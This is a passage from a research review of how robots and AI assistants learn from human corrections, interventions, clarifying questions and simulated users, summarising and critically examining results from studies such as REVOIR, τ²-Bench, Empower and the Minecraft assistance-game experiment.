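All the differences except the last were statistically significant. Participants could push both robots in the same way, so the improvement came from how the robot interpreted the pushes. But the pushes were easy to interpret in this experiment, because the researchers told participants what to want and gave the robot the relevant feature for each task.

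### What a push cannot express

A robot may draw the wrong conclusion from a person's push if it doesn't represent the feature the person cares about. A robot that represents only height and tilt, for example, can explain a push away from a laptop only as a preference about height or tilt. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) points out that tracking uncertainty does not solve this problem if the robot considers only which of its explanations is correct, and not whether any of them is.

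Even a robot with the right features may not be able to tell which feature a person's correction refers to. If a cup stands beside the laptop, pushing the robot away from the laptop also pushes it away from the cup. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose letting people change the scene instead of the robot's motion. The robot repeats the same motion in a virtual environment while the person moves objects until the motion is acceptable. Because the robot's path stays fixed, only the moved object can explain the correction.

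When Ngui and colleagues tested this with a laptop and a cup, robot corrections could not teach any of their models that only the laptop mattered. With scene corrections, one model learned a rule close to the correct one, and two others marked too large an area as off limits. Scene corrections can also express preferences that no push can, such as keeping the cup away from the laptop while the robot is elsewhere. But the researchers made all the corrections themselves, so the test does not show whether other people would choose to correct the scene or do it clearly.

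### When people do not intervene

Under the update rule of Bajcsy and colleagues, the weights stay the same if nobody pushes the robot. Other methods treat the absence of a correction as approval. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliably a missing correction signals approval.

Each of 60 participants supervised a robot arm as it tried to put 64 shapes into holes of the matching colour, and could take hold of the arm at any time. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections, but it followed preset paths. Without help, the robot would have succeeded on 75 per cent of trials for half the participants and 25 per cent for the other half.

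| | Weak robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that would succeed without help | 25% | 75% |
| Coming failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Coming successes that people interrupted | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Participants missed fewer of the competent robot's mistakes, though the researchers had expected them to trust it and miss more. They also corrected it about a second earlier when its motion was efficient or made its goal clear. The paper suggests that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a weak one the benefit of the doubt.

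These rates show how much a robot could learn from a supervisor's silence. People supervising the weak robot were about 9 times as likely to leave it alone when it was going to succeed as when it was going to fail. With the competent robot, they were about 32 times as likely. Given how often each robot failed, about 26 per cent of the weak robot's uncorrected trials were going to fail, compared with 1 per cent of the competent robot's. The paper instead gives 4.1 and 7.1 per cent, which do not fit its other rates. It advises designers to rely less on silence when a robot is competent, but the rates in the table support relying on it more.

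The timing of an intervention may also be informative. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 3,585 corrections from 120 people doing the same kind of task. They trained a model on seven features of the robot's motion and progress to predict when people would intervene. It predicted corrections better than a model that used only the efficiency of the robot's path, the usual measure in Boltzmann models of intervention.

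Timing helped the algorithm infer the person's goal from the start of a correction, when it had only the person's grip position and initial direction of movement. The benefit disappeared when the analysis included corrections made in the last tenth of the robot's path. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very close to the correct hole. A robot could therefore use timing to respond sooner, though the researchers tested this only on recorded data.

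### Steering the assistance

In shared control, a person and software both send commands to the same machine. The software usually infers the person's goal by assuming that they steer as they would without help. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) tested this assumption in two experiments.

In the first experiment, 24 people used arrow keys to move a fast ball around a screen and pop bubbles. They played for one minute each under direct control, with assistance, and with "guided autonomy". With assistance, the ball's movement was the average of the player's command and the software's. Under guided autonomy, the software moved the ball by itself and used the player's key presses only to infer which bubble the player wanted.

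More assistance led to much higher scores, and the type of control explained about 86 per cent of the variation in bubbles popped. Assistance also changed how people played. The table shows how many of the 24 people described each approach.

| Approach | Direct control | Assistance | Guided autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a specific strategy | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Steering in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
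| Following the robot | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Pressing keys at random | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Giving minimal input | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The recorded keypresses supported these descriptions. Players changed direction less with assistance than under direct control (by about 0.6 standard deviations of the paired differences), and least under guided autonomy. The software treated even random keypresses as evidence of a goal. This did no harm in the game because every bubble was worth the same, but it could have caused serious errors if the player had needed to pop a particular one.

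In the second experiment, 30 passers-by used a joystick to try to pick up one of two sweet-filled cups with a robot arm. The software's set of possible goals left out the cups and instead contained three false goals arranged in a triangle around them, so its "assistance" pulled the arm away. After each person had made four attempts, the researchers made the task easier for those who had succeeded at most once and harder for those who had succeeded at least three times.

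| Attempts | Weight on the person's command | Speed | People | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 50% | Normal | 30 | 42 of 120 (35%) |
| Second four, easier | 80% | Half | 16 | 61 of 64 (95%) |
| Second four, unchanged | 50% | Normal | 9 | 16 of 36 (44%) |
| Second four, harder | 20% | 1.5 times normal | 5 | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Everyone succeeded at least once, which Aronson and Short argue would have been impossible if people had steered as if unassisted. But success alone does not prove that people changed their strategy, because someone who keeps steering towards the cup also corrects for being pulled off course.

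The harder setting provides better evidence. If a person pushes directly against the software's pull at full strength, the arm still moves the wrong way at 60 per cent of full speed (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6). People could not overpower the software, but they could weaken its pull towards a false goal by pushing away from that goal, which lowered the software's estimate of how likely they were to want it. However, only the five most successful participants tried this setting, and the arm could also have caught a cup while passing over it.

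Participants described using the assistance in ways its model of the person did not include. Several found a position above a cup where the arm stayed fairly steady, then started the descent. One first moved the joystick around to learn how the arm responded. The software would have treated those movements as evidence about a goal.

People also improved slightly with practice. They averaged 0.3 more successes in the last four attempts of each set than in the first four (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.56). Some of this improvement may have come from learning to use the arm rather than adapting to the assistance. The study had no unassisted condition that could separate the two.

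A designer could retrain the model on people who have adapted, but they may then adapt to the new assistant. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) warns of this cycle and proposes treating the assistant as part of the machine the person controls. A designer can then study which movements the combined system allows, whatever the person's goal. In the cup experiment, this analysis would show that a person with 20 per cent of the control cannot directly overcome a full-strength pull.

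### Correcting an assistant by breaking blocks

In the Minecraft study from *AssistanceZero*, people could teach the assistant only by building and breaking blocks. Sixteen participants each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, once alone and once with each of three assistants. One assistant learned by playing an assistance game. Another learned to predict human builders and then to imitate a human assistant. The third was an experienced human player. None of the assistants could see the house plan.

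The table shows participants' ratings, along with the number of blocks a simulated builder placed or broke in a separate test.

| Assistant | Helpfulness, out of 5 | Actions by the simulated builder |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 245 |
| Trained to imitate | 1.7 | 241 |
| Trained with an assistance game | 3.1 | 179 |
| Experienced human | 4.0 | |

Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than when building alone. The 27 per cent reduction implied by the table applies only to the simulated builder.

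Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. When it built walls too high, for example, a person could break one of the extra blocks, and the assistant would remove others. The assistant's neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location, and a single correction can change its predictions for a whole row.

The study does not measure how much these corrections contributed to the assistant's success, because participants did not try a version that ignored corrections. In a simulated test, removing the network's memory of earlier moves reduced the assistant's share of the house from 25 per cent to about zero, but that memory included ordinary building as well as corrections.

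The choice of simulated people used in training also affected the results, even though they could all take the same actions. Assistants trained with near-optimal builders performed worst when paired with other simulated builders. The best assistants trained with a model that combined planning with imitation of recorded human play. Assistants therefore needed a realistic model of how people use their actions, as well as a correct list of those actions.

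Participants could break a block to show that it was wrong, but they could not explain whether the problem was its material, its position or the height of the whole wall. They also could not reserve part of the house for themselves or ask the assistant to wait. Like the players in the Lunar Lander study, they could not switch the assistant off.

### Switching conversation off

Testing whether speech helps requires comparing an assistant that people can talk to with an otherwise identical one that they can't. *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* (Chen, Fried and Topcu, 2024) comes close to this with a maze game based on the board game Gnomes at Night. The 150 participants, recruited online, each played five rounds with another person, a software agent that could exchange messages, or a mute agent with the same planner.

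The two players take turns moving a shared piece through a nine-by-nine maze to reach a treasure. Each sees different walls, which block only that player's moves, and only one of them can see the treasure. The agent's planner initially assumes that the person can move in any direction from any square. If the agent suggests a move and the person replies that a wall is in the way, the planner removes that move at that square from the person's assumed action space. The mute agent never receives these replies, so it keeps planning for moves the person cannot make.

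The messages have less influence over the agent's own moves. A language model, GPT-3.5, sorts each message into one of nine categories: the five possible moves (including staying put), acceptance, rejection, a question, or no response. If the person asks for a particular move, the planner uses the request only to choose between moves it already rates as equally good.

The language model also made mistakes. In a test on conversations between human players, it identified the intended category 74 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent accuracy when it predicted the next move directly. During the games, the agent learned the general layout of the person's walls but recorded some walls that did not exist.

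Teams with the talking agent needed significantly fewer turns than teams with the mute one, and their median was lower in four of the five rounds. The effect was small compared with the variation between rounds. The published test statistic implies that the type of partner, including human partners, explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in turns. In the same four rounds, teams with the talking agent took less time or about as long, even though they had to exchange messages.

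The exception was the fifth round, where a long wall blocked the person's access to the treasure. Human pairs did much better than teams with either agent, and talking to the agent gave no advantage. Chen and colleagues suggest that players needed to agree on a longer plan, but the agent's messages about moves covered only one step at a time.

The experiment also cannot separate the benefit of the agent speaking from the benefit of it listening, because muting the agent silenced both players. The talking agent sent about 18 messages per round, while its human partner sent about nine. The agent used some of its messages to tell the person about walls on its side, and it could also answer questions about the treasure. People might therefore have done better even if the agent had ignored everything they said. An experiment with an agent that could send messages but not receive them would test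 this.

Two other experimental designs vary what the robot communicates. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm asks for demonstrations without context, after showing its current behaviour, or after explaining which feature it is unsure about. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) compares remote control without help, blended control, and blended control with added signals from the robot. These comparisons can test whether people act more usefully when they know more about the robot, but not the effect of letting people speak, interrupt or override it, because the person's options stay the same.

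## Tests of language assistants that let users speak, correct and act

Muting the software agent in the maze experiment also silenced the person, so the result could not show how much the agent gained by listening. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of CLIPS by keeping the person's movements and speech the same and varying only the evidence that the assistant used.

### Combining moves and instructions

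CLIPS starts with every goal equally likely, then updates the probabilities the same way for moves and for sentences. Suppose the person wants one of four gems. Their steps are four times as likely if they want the yellow or red gem as if they want either of the others, and their request is four times as likely if they want the yellow or blue one. Either clue alone would raise the probability of yellow from 25 to 40 per cent, and both together raise it to 64 per cent.

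A person's action can also supply information that their request leaves out. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives". The assistant can infer from the number of plates how many to bring.

CLIPS does not use its own moves as evidence of the person's goal. It assumes that the person has planned for both players, so if it counted its own moves, an assistant that had stood still so far might infer that the plan did not need its help. To choose an action, it averages the cost of each option over all the goals the person might have. If someone asks for a red door to be unlocked and there are two, it picks the one that leads to both of the likely gems.

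The researchers wrote 30 problems for the game of keys and gems and 25 for a simulated home. The table shows the average probability the assistant gave to the person's real goal, and the length of the resulting plan relative to the plan from the full version of CLIPS.

| Evidence used | Real goal, game | Plan length, game | Real goal, home | Plan length, home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves and instructions | 74% | 1.00 | 63% | 1.00 |
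| Instructions only | 55% | 1.26 | 37% | 1.33 |
| Moves only | 31% | 1.68 | 25% | 1.30 |

In the game, ignoring speech lowered the assistant's performance more than ignoring moves did. An assistant that used only moves did little better than the 25 per cent it would get by guessing. The size of the gap depends on the problems, however, because in some of them the person speaks before moving, which leaves an assistant that ignores speech with no evidence.

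The full version also came close to human judgement. The researchers showed the game problems to 100 people, who gave the real goal an average probability of 67 per cent. Their average ratings of the possible goals correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.93.

### Asking now or being corrected later

REVOIR, the assistant built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, can ask what an ambiguous instruction means, which CLIPS cannot. Before asking, it estimates whether the question is worth the user's time. It keeps a weighted list of five things the user might mean, drafts an answer and scores it against each, which gives the value of answering now. To value a question, it simulates the user's reply under each meaning, updates the weights, then drafts and scores a new answer. It asks the question when the expected score after the reply, minus a penalty for the exchange, is higher than the value of answering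 now.

If the user can correct a bad answer, answering now is worth more. REVOIR adds this term to its value:

chance of a correction × (expected score after the correction − cost of the correction)

It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the weight on the most likely meaning. If the assistant's answer ends the conversation, the correction term is zero.

For example, a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. REVOIR assigns a 60 per cent probability to the user meaning the 1947 film and 40 per cent to the 1994 remake. Suppose an answer about the right film scores 1 and an answer about the wrong one scores 0. A correction subtracts 0.1 from the score, and a question and its reply together also subtract 0.1.

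| | Assistant's answer ends the conversation | User can correct the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96 |
| Ask first | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |

REVOIR therefore asks in the first case and answers in the second. Answering first is better in the second case only because a wrong answer does no harm. If a wrong answer lost the user 0.3 units, answering now would be worth 0.84, and REVOIR would ask. The formal model allows for such losses, but the question-answering tests penalized only long messages.

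Those tests used 380 combinations of an ambiguous question and an intended meaning. The language model GPT-4o-mini played the user. The table shows the average number of questions and corrections per conversation when the small model Llama-3.1-8B ran the assistant. The word budget is the message length that REVOIR allows without penalty.

| Method | Questions, if the assistant ends the conversation | Questions, if the user ends it | Corrections, if the user ends it | Total, if the user ends it |
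|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 3.85 |
| Ordinary prompting (ReAct) | 3.80 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 5.09 |
| Asking until fairly certain | 3.86 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 11.86 |

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that only REVOIR needed fewer clarifications in total when the user, rather than the assistant, decided when to stop. This is true for six of the seven word budgets they tried. With the smallest budget, REVOIR asked half as many questions, but the added corrections outnumbered the questions it saved. Every other method needed more clarifications. Some increase is expected because users can't make corrections when the assistant ends the conversation, so if an assistant keeps asking as before, any corrections add to its total.

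REVOIR's best average correctness score was 0.55 out of 1 when the assistant ended the conversation and 0.57 when the user did. With the same model, an assistant that answered at once scored 0.49, and one that had seen the reference answer scored 0.62. REVOIR therefore closed about 47 per cent of the gap between those two scores when the assistant ended the conversation and 60 per cent when the user did.

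The researchers also tested Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. REVOIR was generally the most accurate of the methods that could ask questions. Under ordinary prompting, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when set to reason for longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking under nearly every method once users could correct it, so REVOIR may not be the only way to get an assistant to rely on corrections. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best when it asked nothing and listed the actors from several versions of the film, because the scoring did not penalise long answers.

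### Household preferences

In the household tests, a simulated user asks for a meal and has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The assistant asks all its questions before it starts work, and the user cannot correct the result. The comparison figures are for the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, and come from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly one-fifth as many questions. It also scored about six points higher than an assistant that always asked.

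These figures are for a version of REVOIR that was given examples of other users' preferences. Without the examples, it satisfied 50 to 52 per cent of preferences, about the same as the assistant that always asked, and asked one eleventh as many questions. Choosing questions well therefore seems to explain why it could ask fewer, while the examples explain roughly half of its lead over the fine-tuned model. REVOIR also scored its plans with the benchmark's own measure, the share of preferences satisfied, which a real user would not supply.

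### Checking the simulated user

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read conversations from the question-answering tests and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The simulated user and the human readers agreed on 72 of 89 conversations, or 81 per cent. But both accepted most answers, so they would have agreed about 70 per cent of the time even if their decisions had been unrelated.

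The simulated user and the readers agreed less about which answers were bad. The simulated user rejected 18 answers and the readers rejected 15, but only eight were the same. This matters for the results on corrections, because REVOIR asks fewer questions by relying on users to reject bad answers. The readers also judged only finished conversations, so the check does not show what they would have typed as a correction.

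Another test gave the simulated user an action that REVOIR's model of the user left out. The user dismissed a clarifying question one time in five, with a reply such as "Just go with your best guess." When the assistant ended the conversation, REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers with both Llama models. With the smaller model, its accuracy held up even when the user dismissed most questions, while ordinary prompting became noticeably less accurate. This suggests that REVOIR can tolerate at least one action missing from its user model, though this omission is mild because a dismissal gives the assistant no false information.

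### When the user has to do the work

REVOIR's users can only talk, but in technical support the customer often has to carry out the repair. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates a customer who has a faulty phone and 30 tools for checking it and changing its settings. The assistant has 13 tools for the phone company's records. It can turn on roaming for the account, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode, so the assistant has to explain what to do and learn from the reply whether it worked.

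To measure the effect of the customer's role, the researchers also let the assistant operate all the tools itself. When the customer had to operate some of them, the success rate fell by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1, to 34 per cent, and by 25 points for o4-mini. Barres and colleagues attribute the fall to difficulty communicating and coordinating with the customer. However, the assistant working alone also received a written summary of the problem and what would count as success, so part of the fall may come from having to find out what was wrong.

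Those models date from early 2025. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists top scores of 99.1 per cent for current models, so they cannot have fallen by 18 points. The best models can now guide a simulated customer through these repairs almost without error.

Physical tasks are still much harder. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a person in a three-dimensional building who can perform 36 kinds of action, including walking, opening, pouring and cutting. The assistant sees what the person sees, as if through smart glasses, and can only give advice, stay silent or declare the task finished. In October 2026, the best of 12 models, Claude Fable 5.1, completed 41.7 per cent of 120 tasks. It completed 85 per cent of tasks that needed a single decision, such as choosing the cheaper of two suppliers, but only 20 per cent of those that needed step-by-step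 guidance.

In 70 to 86 per cent of failures, depending on the model, the first mistake was misreading the scene or forgetting something, so the low scores do not show that guiding a person is the main difficulty. For Claude Fable 5.1, 13.6 per cent of first mistakes were failures to turn the goal into instructions the person could follow. Poor guidance also wasted effort. In the tasks Claude Fable 5.1 completed for a simulated blind user, the user took almost seven times as many actions as with a perfect assistant.

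The simulated person completed every task with a perfect assistant and none without help. The second result is weak evidence about real people, because the researchers told the simulated person to follow the assistant's guidance instead of its own intentions. Someone putting away 14 bottles of chemicals would presumably get a few right alone. The simulated person also cannot end the task, so if the assistant wrongly announces that the task is finished, the test ends in failure.

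### Finishing only the predictable code

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* presents an assistant called Empower that suggests the next piece of a program. In the formal model, the user can accept or reject the suggestion and then type something, or declare the program finished. The user cannot edit earlier code, ask for a suggestion or explain what is wrong with one.

The training uses only finished text, with no record of what anyone accepted or rejected. It assumes that people would accept a suggestion identical to what they went on to write, so the main question is how long each suggestion should be. Starting from a random point in a program, the method adds the following tokens, which are words or parts of words, for as long as a language model gives the whole sequence a probability above a threshold:

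probability of the suggested text > 2^−η

With η at 0.32, the threshold is about 80 per cent. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 99, 98, 95 and 60 per cent, the first three together have a probability of 92 per cent, and adding the fourth lowers it to 55 per cent. The assistant therefore learns to stop after three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

The paper justifies this rule by its link to effective empowerment, the information that people's actions carry into the future. A predictable action carries little information, so little is lost if the assistant takes it over. The rule shares that measure's weakness of giving little weight to rare but important choices. If 95 per cent of programmers would write "less than or equal to" at some point but this one needs "less than", the assistant may fill in the common version, and the programmer has to notice the error.

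In simulations, a language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. When Llama-3.1-8B was the assistant and Gemma-3-27B the programmer, they solved 17.6 per cent of problems with Empower training and at most 7 per cent with the alternatives. The simulated programmer could type only ten tokens at a time for up to 50 rounds, or 500 tokens in all. This limit may have made good suggestions more valuable than they would be to a programmer who could keep typing.

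In a study with 18 programmers, the researchers then compared Empower with an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Each person attempted a problem alone for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes on the same problem with each assistant, without knowing which was which.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People who would most enjoy using it | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
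| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 per person compared with 21. The preference for Empower was statistically significant, but people may have preferred it because its suggestions were fewer and shorter, rather than because of where the suggestions stopped. A comparison with an untrained assistant that made equally short suggestions would help separate these explanations. The published measures also do not show whether people wrote better programs.

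Unlike the simulated programmers, real programmers in the study deleted text they had already accepted, which the formal model does not allow. They also preferred longer suggestions than the simulations used. In a pilot study, people tended to prefer η = 4, which lets the assistant continue until the probability of the whole suggestion falls to about 6 per cent.

### What simulated users leave out

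A simulated user does only what its prompt and tools allow. REVOIR's user is told to answer any question that its background information covers and to dismiss the rest as irrelevant. InteractiveWorld's user is told to follow the assistant's instructions, and the customer in *τ²-Bench* uses the phone only when the assistant asks. In all three simulations, the assistant also finishes its turn before the user can respond. They therefore cannot show how an assistant would react if someone interrupted it halfway through a job or took the job back. Companies that run such assistants could learn from their own records how often users do this.

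Simulated users also break the rules they are given. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, tested the same assistant, GPT-5.5, with seven models playing the customer. Its success rate ranged from 83 to 97 per cent on the phone repairs and from 59 to 89 per cent on retail tasks. In 24 per cent of successful conversations, the simulated customer broke its instructions.

The most common violation was giving information before the assistant asked for it. This hardly changed the success rate, but the assistant made about one fewer tool call per successful conversation, so it passed an easier test than the designers intended. In one conversation, the customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never used the tool, so the phone stayed in airplane mode. An assistant that learns from such conversations may learn the wrong relationship between what people say and what they do.

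Barres and colleagues argued that giving simulated customers a fixed set of tools makes them more reliable. Reviewing conversations by hand, they found customer errors in 16 per cent of phone repairs, where the customer had tools, and in 40 per cent of retail conversations, where it could only talk. Jain and Sandhu found the reverse, with all seven of their simulated customers following instructions least reliably in the phone repairs. The two studies used different models and standards, and Jain and Sandhu used a language model to do the marking, but together the results give little reason to think that a list of tools is enough to make a simulated user behave as intended.

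Even a simulated user that follows its instructions perfectly may not behave like a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark. The simulated users were more cooperative and gave more information at the start. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, while people were more likely to object. The assistant succeeded more often with simulated users than with people. On a scale of similarity to human behaviour and judgement, the best simulated user scored 76 out of 100, compared with 93 for one group of people measured against another. More capable models were not reliably better at playing the user.

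In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. Tests with simulated users overestimated the assistant's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. Simulated users were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score therefore cannot correct these errors.

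The gap between simulated and real programmers is especially wide in how often they accept suggestions. In the Empower simulations with Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, one simulated programmer accepted 67 per cent of suggestions and another accepted 32 per cent, while real programmers accepted 8 per cent. Suggestions differed in length between the two settings, and the editor kept offering them to real programmers as they typed. But the simulated programmers were also prompted to accept anything that helped and introduced no bugs, and not to reject a suggestion for being minor. Real programmers had no such rule and could ignore a correct suggestion because they were typing something else.
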